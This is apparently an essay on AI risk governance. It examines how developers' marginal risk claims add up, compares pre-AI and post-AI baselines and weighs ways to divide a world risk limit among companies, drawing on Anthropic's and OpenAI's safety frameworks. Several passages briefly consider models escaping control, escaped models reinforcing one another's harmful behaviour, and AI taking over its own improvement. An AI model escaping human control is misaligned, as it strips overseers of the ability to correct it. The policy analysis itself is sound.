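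The EU's Code of Practice seems to let a company decide how much security against theft it needs by comparing its models with openly available ones. It is less clear whether the company may choose its safeguards against harmful use the same way.

### When the total would stay the same

A company that lowers its safeguards on these grounds has to know how capable the competitor's model is, how good the competitor's safeguards are, and that the total risk won't rise. All three are hard to establish. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in 2025, it applied stricter safeguards because it could not determine whether its own model had passed the threshold. It would know much less about a competitor's model, and competitors keep some of their safeguards secret.

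Even with perfect information, the total risk stays the same only under certain conditions. For deliberate misuse, Williams and colleagues list three: attackers know about the competitor's riskier model, can easily switch to it, and gain nothing from using both models together.

Suppose ten groups a year want to make a biological weapon. An unguarded model gives each group that uses it a 1 in 10,000 chance of success, and a guarded one gives no useful help. Four of the groups know about one company's unguarded model, so the total risk is 4 × 10⁻⁴ a year. If a better-known company drops its safeguards too, the other six groups can use its model, and the total rises to 10⁻³. If all ten groups use both models and this triples each group's chance, the total reaches 3 × 10⁻³. Each company could still truthfully report that its model gives an attacker no more help than the other's.

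The number of accidents a model causes depends partly on how many people use it. Suppose one company's chatbot has 100 million users, and its bad medical advice kills one in 10 million of them a year, or 10 people. Another company's chatbot has 500 million users, and its safeguards keep the rate at one in 100 million, or 5 people a year. If the second company adopted the first company's standard, its chatbot would kill 50 people a year and the total would rise from 15 to 60, even though the risk per user would be no higher than that of a chatbot already on the market.

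The argument is weakest for loss of control. If one poorly guarded model has a 1% chance of escaping control, a second could double the total chance. Williams and colleagues add that several escaped models might reinforce one another's harmful behaviour.

They also describe two ways in which standards could decline. One careless company might trigger a sudden drop as the others follow, or many small reductions might add up without anyone noticing. OpenAI's promise to stay more protective than the competitor helps only a little with the sudden drop. Suppose nine companies have safeguards that stop 99% of attempted misuse, and a tenth company's safeguards stop 50%. If the nine reduce theirs to 51%, each is still more protective than the tenth, but the share of attempted misuse that gets past them has risen from 1% to 49%.

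### The frameworks in late 2026

Anthropic rewrote its framework in February 2026. The version in force since 8 July, the *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), starts from the premise that overall risk depends on many developers. It separates what Anthropic will do regardless of others from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic does not commit to following the industry recommendations on its own.

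Williams and Freund explain in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* how this changes the baseline. The old policy started from strict safeguards that Anthropic might loosen if competitors were careless. The new one starts from more modest safeguards, which Anthropic will tighten if competitors do the same or if it has a clear lead. Anthropic has not weakened its existing safeguards, but it has dropped its earlier commitment to pause if it could not keep risks acceptable. Williams and Freund were critical at first but became more positive, partly because the old commitment had always had an escape clause.

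The new commitments about competitors apply to "highly capable" models, roughly those that could automate or dramatically speed up AI research.

| Situation | What Anthropic commits to |
| --- | --- |
| Anthropic has or will soon have such a model, and clearly no competitor will soon | Delay as needed until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained |
| Every competitor that has or will soon have such a model can make that argument | Match or exceed their risk reduction, and delay until it can |
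| At least one competitor has such a model and cannot make that argument | No specific commitment to delay |

The last row follows from the wording of the other two. One careless competitor is enough to release Anthropic from its promise to delay, though Anthropic says it would strongly consider pausing in situations the commitments do not cover.

The policy has better rules for reporting the industry's total risk. If Anthropic finds that risk high and goes ahead partly because its own contribution is small, it must explain in its risk report how it compares with competitors, what the benefits are and what it has done to encourage regulation. If the marginal argument plays a major role, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body that oversees the company's mission, must approve the report. Anthropic has also promised to acknowledge when a model's absolute risk is significant,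 however little it adds to everyone else's.

On 10 November 2026 Anthropic announced that it had met its threshold for accelerated AI research. Zinner (2026) reports in *Derived from Lagging Indicators* that the company based this on the models it expects to build and its overall rate of progress. A day earlier it had judged that its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not meet the threshold, though it was uncertain. Zinner notes that both judgements can be true, because the first concerns the company's research as a whole and the second a single model. The commitments in the table refer to a model that Anthropic has or will soon have, so it is debatable whether meeting the threshold in this way brings them into force.

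OpenAI was still using its framework on 1 September 2026, when its *Path to Astra* announced that Astra was the company's first model to reach the critical level for cyberattacks. But two weeks earlier, *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) had reported that the company was rewriting the framework, so the competitor clause may change. The article put the computing overhead of OpenAI's new monitoring at about 20%. A competitor that skips such monitoring avoids that overhead, which helps explain why companies want such a clause.

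### A fixed baseline or a moving one

Small marginal risks can add up to a large total. Alaga and Chen's *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* (2025) separates two baselines that developers often leave unclear. A pre-AI baseline is a world without modern AI, such as one with only 2023 technology. A post-AI baseline includes the most dangerous models already available.

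The figures in the table are invented and are in units of 10⁻⁴ a year. The risk without AI is 1.0, and a developer may release a model if it adds no more than 0.5 to the risk.

| Model, in order of release | Total risk after release | Added to the pre-AI baseline | Added to the post-AI baseline |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 1.4 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| B | 1.8 | 0.8 | 0.4 |
| C | 2.2 | 1.2 | 0.4 |
| D, equivalent to C | 2.2 | 1.2 | 0 |

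All four models pass against the post-AI baseline, and the total risk more than doubles. Only A passes against the pre-AI baseline. But if a company ignores the rule and releases B and C anyway, the pre-AI baseline still keeps D off the market, even though D would then add no risk on these figures.

The Frontier Model Forum, an association of leading AI companies, described the drawbacks of both approaches in June 2025. A fixed baseline gives clear limits, but it could handicap careful developers if others go ahead with weaker safeguards, and it ignores changes in the threat unrelated to AI. A moving baseline responds to such changes but permits "risk creep", the accumulation of many small increases. A single irresponsible release also shifts the moving baseline for everyone. The Forum's members at the time were the same six companies that Williams and colleagues identified, so it was describing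 a problem in its own members' frameworks.

The Forum suggests that developers could commit to standards at least as strict as those currently common in the industry, and share enough information to show that they meet them. That would stop a company from falling behind the others, but the total risk would still grow with the number of companies and models.

Some frameworks use both baselines. Anthropic still compares against a world with only the best models of 2023 when it defines how much help with new biological weapons is dangerous, but it may compare against competitors when it decides whether to proceed. Using both is reasonable if the company reports both results. Alaga and Chen recommend that developers state which baseline they use and prepare to reduce the aggregate risk by the time it becomes unacceptable. To do that, someone has to track the total column in the table. Ziosi and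 colleagues list as an open problem how to measure risk so that this accumulation is visible when companies use different baselines.

### Ten companies at 1% a month

Some critics reject marginal risk altogether as a basis for decisions. If ten companies each raise the total risk by 1% a month, together they raise it by about 10% a month, which more than triples it in a year if the increases compound. A company can also meet a marginal limit by splitting an increase across several releases. If the limit is a 2% increase for each release, a company that wants to raise the total by 6% in a quarter can release three models instead of one.

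The critics add that there are only three to ten leading developers, depending on which ones count as leading. If the total risk is divided equally among them, each accounts for between a third and a tenth of it. If the total is an unacceptable chance of human extinction, a tenth of it is probably unacceptable too.

Defenders of marginal reasoning reply that one more developer can add much less than a proportional share of the risk. Suppose each developer has an 80% chance of building an AI capable of killing everyone, and the first to succeed has only a 10% chance of making it safe enough. If that first AI is safe, it prevents later disasters. With n developers, the chance of disaster is (1 − 0.2ⁿ) × 0.9.

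| Developers | Chance that someone builds it | Chance of disaster | Added by the last developer |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 80% | 72% | 72 points |
| 2 | 96% | 86.4% | 14.4 points |
| 3 | 99.2% | 89.28% | 2.88 points |

The third developer raises the chance of disaster by only 2.88 percentage points, far less than a third of the total. The calculation is correct, but it is a poor defence of the third developer because the three developers are identical and each can claim to be the third. Their three claims add up to 8.64 points, which leaves the other 80.64 points of risk unassigned. An equal split would give each developer 29.76 points.

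The example also depends on its extreme probabilities. If each developer had a 1% chance of building such an AI instead of 80%, the chance of disaster would be 0.9% with one developer, 1.79% with two and 2.67% with three. The third would then add 0.88 points, almost as much as the first. Simply adding the developers' risks together becomes more accurate as the risks get lower.

The critics concede that their simple calculation overstates each developer's marginal risk, for two reasons. Risks overlap, because a second AI that could kill everyone adds no deaths if the first has already done so. Risks are also correlated, because developers use similar technology. If a method they all use has a 10% chance of being unsafe, and an unsafe method leads to disaster whoever applies it, the total risk is 10% whether one company uses it or ten do. However, more developers also mean more competition,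 which may lead all of them to take greater risks.

### Dividing a world limit

As an invented example of a limit on the total risk, suppose the world accepted a 10⁻³ chance per year that AI causes an event killing a million people or more. That is one such event in a thousand years on average, which is fairly lenient. HSE's line for one chemical site, extended to a million deaths, allows 10⁻⁸ a year, so all 1,400 British sites together would be allowed 1.4 × 10⁻⁵, about a seventieth of the AI limit.

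If there are ten developers with five models each, equal division gives each developer 10⁻⁴ and each model 2 × 10⁻⁵. It is important to divide by developer first, because if the limit were divided directly among the 50 models, a developer could increase its share by adding models, at the other nine's expense. With a fixed share for each developer, a company that goes from five models to six has to reduce each model's allowance from 2 × 10⁻⁵ to about 1.7 × 10⁻⁵, and nobody else is affected. The regulator would still have to treat companies under common control as one developer, as California's SB 53 does for revenue, or a company could gain a second share by splitting itself in two.

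An eleventh developer is harder to accommodate, because giving it the same 10⁻⁴ as the others raises the total allowance to 1.1 × 10⁻³, 10% above the world limit. The regulator could keep to the limit by cutting every developer's share to 9.1 × 10⁻⁵ and every model's to 1.8 × 10⁻⁵, but then ten companies would have to make their existing models safer because another had entered the market. It could instead refuse the newcomer, or let it buy part of another company's share.

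Different rules for dividing the limit lead to different totals as companies join. The table assumes that every developer uses its whole allowance and that the risks are separate.

| Rule | Total with 10 developers | With 11 | With 20 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Equal shares of a fixed total | 10⁻³ | 10⁻³ | 10⁻³ |
| A fixed 10⁻⁴ for each developer | 10⁻³ | 1.1 × 10⁻³ | 2 × 10⁻³ |
| Shares of a fixed total by use | 10⁻³ | 10⁻³ | 10⁻³ |
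| Each newcomer may add 10% to the current total | 10⁻³ | 1.1 × 10⁻³ | 2.6 × 10⁻³ |

Dividing the limit by use avoids one unfairness of dividing it equally. If one developer handles 55% of the world's AI tasks and nine others handle 5% each, equal shares require each of the large developer's tasks to be 11 times as safe as a competitor's. Dividing by use gives the large developer 5.5 × 10⁻⁴ and the others 5 × 10⁻⁵ each, which is the same allowance per task.

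But use is a poor measure of risk. A company's most dangerous model may be one with few users because the company uses it only for its own research. Nobody can count the use of a model whose weights anyone can download. A newcomer has no users, so it gets no allowance unless the regulator reserves one. Companies could also increase their allowance by winning customers, which would encourage a race for market share.

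The marginal rule is the worst of the four. It sets no ceiling on total risk, and each newcomer may add more than the last because the baseline has grown. The eleventh developer may add 10⁻⁴, and the twentieth 2.4 × 10⁻⁴. The rule is also unfair where risks overlap. If the same attackers would use whichever model is available, it assigns the whole risk to the first company to release one and none to later companies.

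A developer might also ask for credit for making others safer. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) argues that Anthropic can reduce the overall risk from AI, compared with a world without the company, by publishing safety methods and setting an example that others follow. If he is right, Anthropic's marginal risk is negative. Some industries accept such trade-offs, and Ziosi and colleagues describe a principle under which a risk can be acceptable if an equal or greater reduction has been achieved elsewhere. But giving this credit when dividing a risk limit among developers would be dangerous, because an extra 10⁻⁴ of risk from Anthropic's models would be real, while the evidence for a reduction at other companies would be Anthropic's own account of its influence. It would be safer for a regulator to credit the improvement to the companies that became safer.

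### Harm in nobody's account

The chance that at least one developer causes a disaster is never greater than the sum of the developers' separate chances, however closely their risks are connected. Ten developers at 10⁻⁴ each have a combined chance of just under 10⁻³ if their risks are independent. If a single shared flaw accounts for all their risk, the combined chance is only 10⁻⁴, and the allocation is ten times stricter than it needed to be. Unlike this sum, the Dutch formula for dividing a national ceiling relies on accidents being independent.

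The rule covers only the disasters that someone has put in an account, and some may be missing from all of them.

Two developers' models could each contribute to a separate attack in the same month, with each attack killing 600,000 people. Together the attacks would kill 1.2 million, but neither would count towards a limit on events that kill at least a million. Nuclear engineers face the same problem when one cause damages several reactors. Attackers could also combine models that are safe separately. If one model is good at planning an attack and another at writing the software for it, each developer could test its own model and find nothing wrong.

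Competition may add further risk. Suppose each of ten developers estimates its risk at 10⁻⁴, assuming it will test new models for six months. Each then cuts testing to two months because its competitors have done so, and its risk rises to 1.5 × 10⁻⁴. The total is now 1.5 × 10⁻³, but the estimates still add up to 10⁻³ unless the developers revise them. Revised estimates would show that all ten have exceeded their shares, and each could blame the excess on competition from the other nine.

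Williams and colleagues describe a worker employed at five asbestos mines, where exposure at any two is enough to cause a fatal cancer. Each mine can argue that the worker would have become ill without it. Some legal systems reject that defence and hold every mine liable. Regulators could treat AI developers similarly and attribute to each developer the risk that its models would pose if the other developers did not exist. This would count some risks several times but leave fewer out.

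The regulator could reserve part of the limit for interactions between different developers' models. If it reserved 2 × 10⁻⁴ of the 10⁻³, each of the ten developers would get 8 × 10⁻⁵ and each model 1.6 × 10⁻⁵. The size of the reserve would be a guess, but without a reserve the regulator would in effect be assuming that models never interact.

Splitting a chemical plant into smaller ones far apart makes the worst accident smaller. But if an AI could kill everyone, its F-N curve ends at about 8 billion deaths, and so do the curves for its developer and for the whole industry. Dividing the industry into more companies doesn't reduce this worst case, so spreading the risk among many companies is no reason to allow more of it in total.

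Human extinction can also happen only once, so an average frequency is a strange way to describe it. A chance of 10⁻³ a year comes to 9.5% over a century. If the world limit were 10⁻³ a year for any event that killed at least a million people, it would allow 1,000 expected deaths a year from events that killed a million and 8 million from extinction. A limit line with a slope of 1 through the point of a million deaths would allow a chance of extinction of only 1.25 × 10⁻⁷ a year, or 2.5 × 10⁻⁹ for each of 50 models sharing it equally. No test or operating record could confirm a figure that low.

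### Who could hold the total

A single company cannot keep the total risk from all developers within a limit, because it controls only its own models and knows too little about the others. Anthropic accepts this in its policy. It thinks the best solution is for third parties to govern all relevant developers, deciding which of them must provide risk analyses and which analyses are good enough. If governments do this through national laws, Anthropic wants them to harmonise their rules, including what counts as evidence, to avoid a race to the bottom. Until then, independent auditors and standards bodies could review companies that volunteer.

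These steps would make assessments comparable, but they would not cap the total risk. If two countries each have ten developers and limit each developer to 10⁻⁴, the limits allow a total risk of 2 × 10⁻³. Someone would still have to decide how many developers there can be, or how each developer's limit falls as their number grows.

Independent evaluators could at least estimate the total risk. METR has assessed four companies in one exercise and has reviewed Anthropic's risk reports in more detail. In its November review, it was allowed to disclose whether Anthropic had removed information and whether METR's findings depended on what was missing. An evaluator with such access at every leading developer could look for shared flaws and dangerous combinations of models, which no company can easily find by itself. But it would need the companies' consent, and it could not order any of them to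 stop.

A national government could set a limit for all developers together. Amodei's outline for American legislation has five elements: risk assessments, testing and auditing, evaluators who work inside the companies, speed limits to prevent AI from fully taking over its own improvement, and pacing of the frontier. He opposes a general pause, partly because he does not want authoritarian states to build powerful AI first.

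A speed limit could apply to each developer or to all of them together. Amodei suggests a wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a much stronger model helps to build the next one. If ten developers each waited 90 days but took turns, a new model could start helping with research somewhere every nine days. The wait would still serve its main purpose of slowing each company's own cycle of self-improvement, but the industry would move faster than any one company. Pacing the frontier, Amodei's fifth element, would have to apply to the companies together to prevent this. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (August 2026) links the pace of development to better monitoring, alignment and security, but it covers only OpenAI.

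The draft bill that Anthropic circulated in Congress would not have shown the total risk from all developers' models, because its test applied to each model separately. According to TechSpot's *Anthropic wants AI models blocked only if they threaten over $1 billion* (2026), the government could have blocked a model only if it threatened more than $1 billion in damage or more than 50 deaths or serious injuries. Yet Anthropic states in its own policy that what matters to society is the risk from all developers' models.

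In a related criticism, Williams and Freund argue that if Anthropic believes the problem is collective, it should press harder for strong regulation. Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewriting of Anthropic's policy, had already said that sufficient regulation did not look likely. That may have been a fair forecast in February 2026. The White House Accord on Super Intelligence has since called for industry-wide steps similar to Amodei's inside evaluators, but not for a limit on total risk.

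National authority also stops at the border. If six of the ten developers were American, the US government could enforce at most 6 × 10⁻⁴ of the world limit, and a foreign developer that ignored its share could use up the rest. Amodei wants the United States to seek coordination with China on AI safety while keeping its export controls, and he welcomed a new hotline between the two countries for reporting AI incidents. The governments could use it to warn each other about a shared flaw, but to divide a world limit they would need to agree on shares, and a country with one developer would probably want a different rule from a country with six.

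Whoever manages the total would also lack reliable estimates for a while. No one can show whether a model's risk is 2 × 10⁻⁵ or 2 × 10⁻⁴ a year. A regulator would probably have to limit things it can count, such as the number of developers with models above a capability threshold, the number of such models in use, and the time between releases. Dutch planners do something similar when they count the people near an LPG station instead of calculating its risk. However, the table they use is based on a risk calculation that engineers had already done, and no such calculation exists yet for AI.
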